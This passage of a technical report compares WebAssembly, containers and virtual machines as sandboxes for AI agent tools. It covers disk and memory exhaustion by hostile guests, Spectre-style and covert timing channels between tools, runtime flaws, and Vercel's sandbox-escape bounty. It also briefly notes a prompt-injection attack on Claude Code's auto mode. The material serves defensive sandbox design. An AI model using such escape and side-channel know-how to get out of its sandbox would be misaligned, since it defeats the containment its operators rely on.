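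Feng's program also moves the stack by a random amount at each function call. There are only about 64 possible positions, so an attacker who can keep trying will soon guess the right one. Feng writes that WebAssembly compilers offer no protection against overflows, but that claim was already out of date at the time.

These measures make bugs harder to exploit, but a memory-safe language prevents most of them. Lehmann and colleagues advise developers to write as little code as possible in C and similar languages. That advice is hard to follow for formats such as PDF, where much of the mature code is in C or C++, so a host should expect some parsers to fail and give them few permissions.

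### Slowing down the host with permitted calls

A tool can also do harm without corrupting anything. A grant for a folder normally limits which files a guest may use, but not how much or how often it may write. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested what a hostile guest could do without such write limits in Wasmtime 24.0.0 and another popular runtime, Wasmer 4.3.2.

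They first traced which operating-system functions a guest could reach through each runtime's WASI functions. They then ran a guest that repeated one permitted operation and measured how fast another program could use the same disk. The table gives that program's disk speeds in megabytes per second.

| What the guest kept doing | Wasmtime: read | Wasmtime: write | Wasmer: read | Wasmer: write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
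| Nothing (no guest running) | 456.36 | 237.50 | 456.36 | 237.50 |
| Forcing file data onto the disk | 28.09 | 0.10 | 178.24 | 62.85 |
| Creating and deleting files | 6.48 | 4.08 | 8.03 | 4.59 |
| Writing large blocks | 1.34 | 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| Reading large blocks | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

One guest could therefore make the disk almost useless to everything else on the computer. The test machine had a conventional hard disk, and a solid-state drive would probably handle competing requests better. On Wasmer, a guest that sent large packets also cut the network speed available to others from 875 to 62 megabits per second.

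The damage was worse if the host granted access to `/dev`, the folder through which Linux programs reach devices. On Wasmtime, a guest could then cut the supply of random numbers from 94.2 to 7.6 megabytes per second. It could also use up the system's limited terminal sessions, after which nobody could log in remotely. The defence is not to grant access to that folder, which an agent tool almost never needs.

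### Why limits on the guest miss this

Fuel and memory caps don't limit the work the host does for a guest. A call that forces data onto the disk uses only a few guest instructions, however long the disk takes. In that test on Wasmtime, the guest's process used only about 10% of processor time while other programs' writes slowed by more than 99%.

Linux control groups can cap a whole process's processor time, disk traffic and network traffic. But the operating system does some of the work in its own threads, and may not count it toward the limits of the process that caused it. Yu and colleagues estimate that this uncounted work took 15% of processor time in the same test. Their estimate may be too high because it treats all non-idle time as work, which could include time spent waiting for a disk, since their monitoring program reports that separately from idle time. The slowdown of the other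 programs doesn't depend on this estimate.

A guest could also exhaust the host's memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes how a guest in Wasmtime could keep requesting handles to files and other objects, make the host allocate buffers of any size, or pass it enormous lists to copy. The host could then crash, which would also stop every other guest in the same process. The flaw affected nearly every host function that accepts a string or a list, including those that application developers had written themselves.

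Wasmtime's developers added four limits in February 2026:

| What the limit covers | Default from version 42 |
|---|---|
| Handles a guest can hold | 1 million |
| Data a guest can copy to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random bytes from one request | 64 MiB |
| Headers of a web request or response | 32 KiB |

They also added the limits to older release lines, but set them high enough that existing programs would keep working. Operators on those lines have to lower the limits to get any protection. The version bundled with Wassette 0.4.0 doesn't have the limits.

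Even the new default limits are high for a small tool, and none of them restricts how often a guest uses the disk. One limit caps the data in a single call, so a guest can stay under it and call again.

### Quotas that help

Yu and colleagues recommend placing a guest's folder on a separate file system with a quota. XFS, a Linux file system, can limit the space used and the number of files. The file limit matters because a disk can run out of room for new file entries while it still has free space. Control groups can limit the rate of reads and writes, which deals with the large transfers in the table.

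Repeatedly forcing data onto the disk is harder to control, because it takes little processor time and moves little data. Yu and colleagues suggest detecting and blocking unusually frequent system calls, though they admit this would require working out each application's normal behaviour.

Every file operation in a WebAssembly sandbox already passes through a host function, so the host could limit each tool call to, for example, 100 new files, 50 MB of writes and ten forced writes to disk, and refuse anything beyond that. A developer could probably build this as a component between the tool and the normal file functions, without changing the runtime. The right limits depend on the tool, but it is easy to recognise a notes tool that suddenly creates 10,000 files.

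The host also needs to limit the total resources used by all guests. A cap of 4 GiB per guest doesn't protect a computer with 16 GB of memory if an attacker can start five guests.

On a personal computer, resource exhaustion is mostly a nuisance, because the user can stop the agent. It is much more serious on a server where one customer's tool can stall everybody else's.

### Learning secrets from timing

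Yu and colleagues point out that two guests could also communicate by forcing data onto the disk, though they did not test this. A notes tool with no network access might slow the disk to signal a 1 and do nothing to signal a 0. A second tool that has network access could read the message by timing its own disk operations. No WIT interface connects the two tools, so inspecting their imports and exports would not reveal the path.

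Branch prediction creates a faster way to leak data. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch in the program will go and starts executing the instructions there before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor. Reading cached data takes measurably less time, so a program with a precise timer can work out what the processor fetched.

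Spectre attacks can bypass a correct bounds check because the processor may read past the boundary before the check finishes. The guest never receives the forbidden value directly, and WebAssembly raises no trap, but the guest can infer the value from the cache.

*Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a hostile guest can exploit the processor's predictions. In a breakout attack, the guest's own code reads outside its memory while the processor acts on a wrong prediction. In a sandbox poisoning attack, the guest trains the processor's predictions so that another guest leaks its own secrets. In a host poisoning attack, the guest does the same to the program that runs the guests, which can expose the data of the host and every guest.

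The researchers demonstrated breakout and poisoning attacks on Lucet, an earlier runtime that shared Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift. Three test programs worked on an older Intel server processor, but only one worked on a newer chip. The researchers also gave the guest precise timing and cache-clearing instructions that WebAssembly doesn't normally offer. Citing earlier research, they argue that a real attacker could do without these. The tests show that the attacks are possible, but are weaker evidence of how much effort one would take against a real service.

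### What Swivel's protection costs

Swivel changes the compiler so that it divides a guest into short straight-line sequences of instructions. Each sequence includes the instructions that keep its memory accesses inside the guest's own memory. A wrong prediction can send the processor to the start of the wrong sequence, but any access there still stays inside the sandbox, which stops breakout attacks.

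Poisoning attacks require additional defenses, and Swivel offers two options. The one with lower overhead places each guest at a random address and clears some of the processor's stored predictions when execution passes between host and guest. This makes poisoning harder but still possible. The stricter option is meant to eliminate poisoning but has much higher overhead. Both options come in a version for ordinary processors and one that uses security features of Intel's 11th-generation chips.

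Disselkoen and colleagues measured the slowdown on a standard set of demanding programs:

| Protection | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement, ordinary processors | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Random placement, Intel features | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Strict, ordinary processors | 47.3% | 86.1% |
| Strict, Intel features | 96.3% | 240.2% |

The older alternative is to insert instructions called fences, which make the processor wait instead of running ahead. Fences at every point where a branch could land made the same programs 1.8 to 7.3 times slower.

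For short tasks, the strict protection can be faster than random placement. Filling in a web page template took 20.8 milliseconds without protection, 34.6 with the strict version for ordinary processors, and 124 with random placement, which has to copy the guest's code for each request. Classifying an image took 9.67 seconds without protection, 9.78 with random placement, and 17.7 with the strict version. Like the template task, many agent tools are brief calls for which the host starts a fresh guest, so the strict protection might be both safer and faster for them.

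Swivel assumes that the compiler and runtime are correct, so it would not have helped against Wasmtime's 2026 flaws. It also assumes that the host process contains no secrets. That is reasonable for a server that only passes requests to guests, but an agent's process often contains the keys to its user's accounts.

### What Wasmtime does now

Wasmtime's *Security* documentation lists a few basic protections against Spectre, covering function table lookups, the `br_table` instruction, and memory accesses where the compiler inserts an explicit bounds check. According to *PR #4092 Implement Spectre mitigations for tab* (cfallin, 2022), the compiled code protects bounds checks by selecting the address with an instruction that depends on the check's actual result rather than a prediction. If the check fails, the code uses a harmless address even while the processor is following the wrong branch.

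Wasmtime uses guard pages by default for 32-bit memories, so there is no explicit bounds check for the processor to mispredict. This prevents one kind of breakout but not all of them. Lucet also used guard pages, and one of the attacks on it made the processor jump past the instructions that keep an address within bounds.

The documentation lists no measure that stops one guest from training the processor's predictions for another guest or the host, so Wasmtime's protections are considerably narrower than Swivel's.

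### When a tool needs its own process

A host should run a tool in a separate process if the tool's code comes from an untrusted source and the host's memory contains data the tool must not read. Both conditions usually hold when an agent installs a stranger's component or runs model-written code. As with runtime flaws, a separate process helps only if it doesn't hold the agent's keys. A service with many customers needs at least one process per customer.

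A user who runs a trusted spreadsheet converter on her own files gains much less from this. An attacker would first have to use a hostile spreadsheet to exploit a bug in the converter and take it over, then carry out a delicate timing attack from inside it.

Removing network access also makes it harder for a guest to send out a secret it has inferred, though it could still hide the secret in the text it returns to the model. Withholding precise clocks makes the measurements harder, but Disselkoen and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs built their own timers.

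Separate processes keep secrets out of the memory that a breakout attack can reach, but one process may still be able to poison the predictions that another relies on. Preventing this takes protections in the operating system and the processor, such as clearing predictions when the processor switches between processes. Processes also start more slowly than WebAssembly guests, so some services put thousands of guests in one process.

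An agent on a personal computer runs far fewer tools, so the overhead of the extra processes is usually acceptable. The extra processes also make the disk and processor quotas more useful, because control groups apply to whole processes and cannot set separate limits for guests that share a process.

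## WebAssembly beside containers and virtual machines

A tool in its own process still shares an operating system with the other programs on the computer. Containers and virtual machines are the usual ways to isolate programs further. In November 2026 the AI research lab Prime Radiant released three prototypes that do the same job with different kinds of isolation. One uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses QEMU, which runs virtual machines.

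### One agent, three sandboxes

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes the design they share. The coding agent (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or a smaller agent called Pi) runs on the user's Mac as usual, and the sandbox runs outside the agent on the same computer. When the model issues a command, the agent sends it to a local server, which runs it in a Linux system and returns the output.

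Willison runs the agent's commands inside the sandbox but keeps the agent itself outside, unlike the hosted service Fly Sprites, which puts the whole agent inside. He chose this design because an agent inside the sandbox can modify itself or its surroundings, and because a boundary between the agent and its commands is easier to audit. But Willison's agent keeps the user's rights, so the sandbox protects the Mac only if the agent has no other way to act. The command that starts Pi therefore switches off its built-in tools.

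All three prototypes use the same protocol, so any of the agents works with any of the sandboxes. The user chooses which folders the commands can access and whether that access is read-only. The network is off unless the user turns on a proxy, which forwards web requests only to hosts on a list. The proxy can also add an API key to requests for a particular host, which keeps the key hidden from the commands and the agent. A hostile command can still make any request that the key permits.

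None of the three boundaries removes the risk of a writable project folder. A hostile command can alter a build script in that folder, and the user may later run the script on the Mac with full rights.

Willison wanted a protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, particularly for small local models, which make more mistakes and fall for prompt injection more easily. Products built on large models need it too. In August, Willison reported on an attack against Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time.

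### How the WebAssembly version runs Linux

WASI has no function for starting another program, which a normal Linux shell needs to do. Linux programs also come as machine code for a particular processor, which a WebAssembly runtime can't run. The WebAssembly prototype avoids both problems by emulating a whole PC.

The emulator, v86, imitates a 32-bit PC at about the level of a Pentium 4. Alpine, a small version of Linux, boots on this emulated PC. When the agent sends the command `ls`, Linux loads the `ls` program, which consists of x86 instructions. v86 translates them into WebAssembly while the program runs. The prototype runs in Node.js, whose engine, V8, compiles the WebAssembly into machine code for the Mac's real processor.

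The emulated PC's memory is part of the WebAssembly module's linear memory. A program that exploits a bug in the PC's Linux kernel therefore controls only the emulated PC. To reach the Mac, it would also need a flaw in V8 or in the code that connects the emulated PC to real files and networks.

That connecting code is JavaScript running with the user's rights, on a host whose developers treat all the code it runs as trusted. The arrangement is still safer than Pyodide on Node.js, because Pyodide lets Python code call JavaScript by design. A Linux program in v86 can access only emulated hardware, so it can escape only by exploiting a bug.

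This prototype runs on V8, a separate engine, so Wasmtime's flaws don't affect it, but V8 can have compiler flaws of its own. Chrome runs V8 in a restricted process for that reason, and Node.js by default does not. An attacker also has more influence over what gets compiled here than in micropython-wasm, where the WebAssembly module never changes. In v86, a hostile program's machine code partly determines the WebAssembly that V8 compiles.

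### Start-up, speed and compatibility

Emulation is slow. *v86 Sandbox Evaluation*, which tested the v86 emulator for running an agent's commands, reports that Alpine Linux took 20 to 25 seconds to cold-start on an unspecified computer. Restoring a saved machine state takes 2 to 3 seconds and needs a file of 80 to 100 MB.

The QEMU prototype uses Quicksand, a Microsoft library that manages virtual machines for agents. Microsoft's *Performance* reports a median start time of 0.37 seconds for Alpine Linux and 0.88 seconds for Ubuntu, a larger version of Linux, on an Apple M3 Max. QEMU can start them this quickly because the processor executes the guest's instructions directly. For this to work, the guest must have the same type of processor as the host, so an ARM Mac runs ARM Linux.

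Without hardware support, QEMU has to translate instructions in software, much as v86 does. Microsoft puts the slowdown at 10 to 50 times, so a one-minute test run would take 10 to 50 minutes. v86 is probably no faster, because a second compiler has to process its output.

Despite their name, Apple's containers each run in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and they usually start in about a second. The Eclectic Light Company's *How fast is a macOS VM, and how small could it be?* (2026) compares a virtual machine with its host, a Mac mini M4 Pro. The virtual machine scored 3,855 in a single-core test, about 2% below the host's 3,948. In the multi-core test it scored 13,222 and the host scored 23,342, but the virtual machine had only 5 of the 14 cores. Because it ran macOS, these figures are only a rough guide to Linux in an Apple container.

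| | v86 in WebAssembly | Apple containers | Quicksand with QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | 32-bit Linux | 64-bit Linux | 64-bit Linux |
| Host computer | Any that runs Node.js 22.19 or later | Macs | macOS, Linux or Windows |
| Start-up | 20–25 s, or 2–3 s from a saved state | About 1 s | 0.37 s for Alpine on an M3 Max |
| Computing speed | Far below the host's | Close to the host's | Close to the host's with hardware support |
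| Main trusted software | V8, v86's JavaScript, Node.js | Apple's hypervisor and device code, macOS | QEMU, the hypervisor, the host's kernel |

v86 runs more software than its age suggests. The evaluation had Python 3.12, Node.js 22 and git working, and could install packages from the internet. But a package whose developer supplies only a 64-bit build won't run.

The main advantage of a WebAssembly sandbox is that it needs no virtualisation support. Many cloud environments are virtual machines that don't let users start another one inside. Simon Willison ran into this when he asked Claude, in the web version of Claude Code, to test a virtual-machine sandbox. Claude was working in a Firecracker virtual machine without access to KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, so the sandbox wouldn't start. v86, an x86 emulator that uses WebAssembly, needs only Node.js and should run there, though slowly.

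### What each boundary relies on

An ordinary container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel provides with separate files, process numbers and network connections. The processes still make system calls (requests to the operating system) directly to the host's kernel, so a single exploitable bug in any part of the kernel they can reach may let them escape the container.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the kernel different sandboxes use. They installed five products on a rented Linux server and recorded the system calls that each sandbox's main process made to the host while a short Python data-analysis script ran.

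| Product | Boundary | Different system calls |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 |
| e2b | Virtual machine (Firecracker) | 13 |
| microsandbox | Virtual machine (libkrun) | 25 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 |
| daytona | Ordinary container | 62 |

gVisor, which Grist also recommends, handles a program's system calls in a substitute kernel written in Go and passes only a limited set to the real one. The figures show what one harmless script caused, not everything an attacker could attempt. Firecracker's filter permits 55 different calls, for instance, and gVisor's permits 84.

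On a Mac or Windows computer, ordinary containers already run inside a virtual machine. Microsoft's *Under the Hood* points out that Docker Desktop starts a hidden one because containers need a Linux kernel. Code that escapes a container first reaches this virtual machine and any folders the user has shared with it. But the containers share one kernel, so they are less separated from each other than Apple's containers are.

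In a virtual machine, the processor checks every memory access by the guest against tables that the hypervisor controls. The guest can therefore run any machine code, including malicious code. The guest's isolation depends on the processor, the hypervisor, the program that emulates its disk and network card, and the parts of the host's kernel that handle its data. On Linux, some of these overlap because the KVM hypervisor is part of the kernel.

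Sharing folders adds more code. On macOS and Linux, Quicksand uses a Python file server that runs on the host. A bug in that server could expose other files even if the hypervisor worked perfectly. Microsoft limits the remaining code by starting QEMU without its default devices and adding only the ones the sandbox needs.

A WebAssembly guest can reach the kernel only through host functions, an interface that can be far narrower than an emulated PC. But no hypervisor checks its memory accesses, so the compiler has to get every check right. A compiler error that a virtual machine would contain can let a WebAssembly guest escape its sandbox.

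### The Vercel challenge

Virtual machines fail too. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could escape the sandbox where its customers run AI-written code. *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the sandbox as a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, which serves as the security boundary. Vercel paid only for findings that broke this boundary, not for suspicions from reading code.

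A researcher found a flaw in the host's Linux kernel that let a guest read the host's memory on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host and took control of it. The kernel's developers have fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News reported no attacks that used it.

Wasmtime had at least 26 security advisories in 2026, but comparing that number with a single kernel flaw is misleading because the Linux kernel has many other flaws. This one also concerned nearly every large cloud provider, because they separate customers with the same layer of the kernel. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun, the virtual-machine engine in microsandbox, out of their ranking by past vulnerabilities because, although it had no published vulnerabilities when they examined it, its developers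 didn't fuzz it and no academic study had tested it. Wasmtime has a continuous public fuzzer on x86-64, but none of the three virtual-machine engines had one.

The kernel flaw was in code that handles network packets, and a guest had to send specially made packets to reach it. A virtual machine can do that because it has a network card. A WASI guest probably could not have triggered the flaw, because it can't send any packets without a network grant, and with one it gets ordinary connections whose packets the host's kernel builds. However, none of Wasmtime's compiler flaws would help someone escape from a plain virtual machine.

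A virtual machine is still the better choice for running arbitrary native code from a stranger, because an attacker can't defeat it through a compiler error and the hardware checks apply whatever the program does. The case for WebAssembly is stronger when the program needs only two or three host functions, because the attacker then has very little host code to exploit.

An outdated sandbox engine can undo the advantage of either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but that products took from 0 to more than 470 days to adopt new versions. The self-hosted edition of e2b had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Wassette has the same problem with Wasmtime.

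### Which agent work suits WebAssembly

WebAssembly works well for a tool that does one job through a few typed functions, such as converting a document, validating data or querying one service. It also suits short programs written by a model, as micropython-wasm and ToolPro show. Both start quickly and need few permissions. Parsers are perhaps the best case, since they process hostile files and often need no permissions.

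Coding agents are harder to fit into a WebAssembly sandbox because they work mainly through a shell. In a typical task, an agent might install a package, start a database, run the tests and open the result in a browser. Microsoft argues that agents work best with a complete computer because models learned from records of people using one. The agent in Monperrus's *wasm agent* has ordinary tools for reading and changing files but no shell, so the model has to write and compile replacements for the command-line programs it would normally use.

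v86 restores the shell, but at a speed that would frustrate anyone compiling a large project. Rivet's *External Sandboxes* lists the work that Rivet's lightweight agent runtime hands over to a full Linux sandbox: native programs that the runtime doesn't support, browsers, large builds, graphical applications, and JavaScript packages that contain native code. The runtime can start the Linux sandbox only when a task needs it, and shut it down afterwards. This seems a sensible division for WebAssembly as well, provided that the agent can't move a hostile tool to the larger sandbox merely because the tool failed in the smaller one.

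According to Willison, Anthropic's Claude.ai runs code in gVisor. Claude Code on a user's computer relies on restrictions that macOS or Linux places on its processes, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine. All three have to run ordinary programs that weren't compiled for WebAssembly.

O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, notes that real projects depend on local databases and internal services. When the sandbox can't reach them, tests fail, and developers are tempted to open the network until little isolation remains. Choosing a different boundary doesn't solve this problem, but a separate test database inside the sandbox would often avoid it. A virtual machine can run one easily. With WebAssembly, the host would more likely provide a function that queries a test copy, which takes more work but gives the tool less access.

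### A WebAssembly guest inside a virtual machine

A host can combine WebAssembly with a virtual machine. Hyperlight Wasm, an open-source system that began at Microsoft, runs the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime inside a very small virtual machine that contains little else besides the guest program. The virtual machine starts in milliseconds because it doesn't load an operating system, which takes up most of an ordinary virtual machine's start-up time.

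A guest's call to a host function leaves the WebAssembly sandbox and then the virtual machine before it reaches the application. An attacker who exploits a compiler flaw in Wasmtime gets control of the small virtual machine but not of the application's process. To read the application's memory, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that passes calls to the host.

The extra boundary makes WebAssembly less convenient. Hyperlight needs hardware virtualisation, which many cloud environments don't provide. Each virtual machine needs memory for its own runtime, whereas a normal Wasmtime process can hold many guests. Every call to the host takes longer because it crosses two boundaries, which matters most for tools that make thousands of small calls. The system also runs only WebAssembly, so it doesn't give an agent a shell.

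A developer can get a similar effect by running an existing WebAssembly application inside an ordinary virtual machine. A Quicksand machine with 512 MB of memory uses that much of the host's memory, plus 50 to 100 MB for QEMU. Start-up takes 0.37 seconds on the M3 Max, which would hardly be noticeable once per session but would add more than six minutes to a job that started a fresh machine for each of 1,000 tool calls. Several tools can share one virtual machine, with WebAssembly separating them, as long as the machine holds no secrets that must be kept from any of them.

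### When two layers fail together

The benefit of a second layer depends on whether the same event can defeat both layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in the runtime and a 5% chance of knowing one in the hypervisor. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of knowing both flaws. If everyone who knows the hypervisor flaw also knows the runtime flaw, perhaps because both came from the same source, the chance is 5%, so adding the hypervisor only halves the risk.

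Wasmtime's compiler and a hypervisor are likely to fail independently because they contain different code and enforce their limits in different ways. For example, a wrong jump in compiled WebAssembly doesn't loosen the limits set by the processor's memory tables. Two nested containers are unlikely to fail independently because both depend on the same kernel.

A system-call filter around a virtual machine limits which system calls an attacker can make after taking over Firecracker's process. But the flaw in the Vercel challenge was in the kernel itself, and the guest reached it through packets that the virtual machine was supposed to send, so restricting Firecracker's system calls would probably not have stopped the attack.

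A WebAssembly sandbox inside a virtual machine also shares some weaknesses with it. Some processor flaws let a guest infer data across both boundaries, so an operator concerned about Spectre attacks still needs protections in the processor and the hypervisor. An operator who neglects updates may leave known flaws in both layers. Language models have also made it easier to search for the second flaw an attacker needs to escape both layers. The researcher who got through Vercel's boundary used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine, and Wasmtime's developers also used language models to search for flaws.

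The most common weakness shared by the WebAssembly sandbox and the virtual machine is a host function that does too much, such as one that runs any database query. Both let a hostile query through as a permitted call, and adding more layers around the guest wouldn't stop it.
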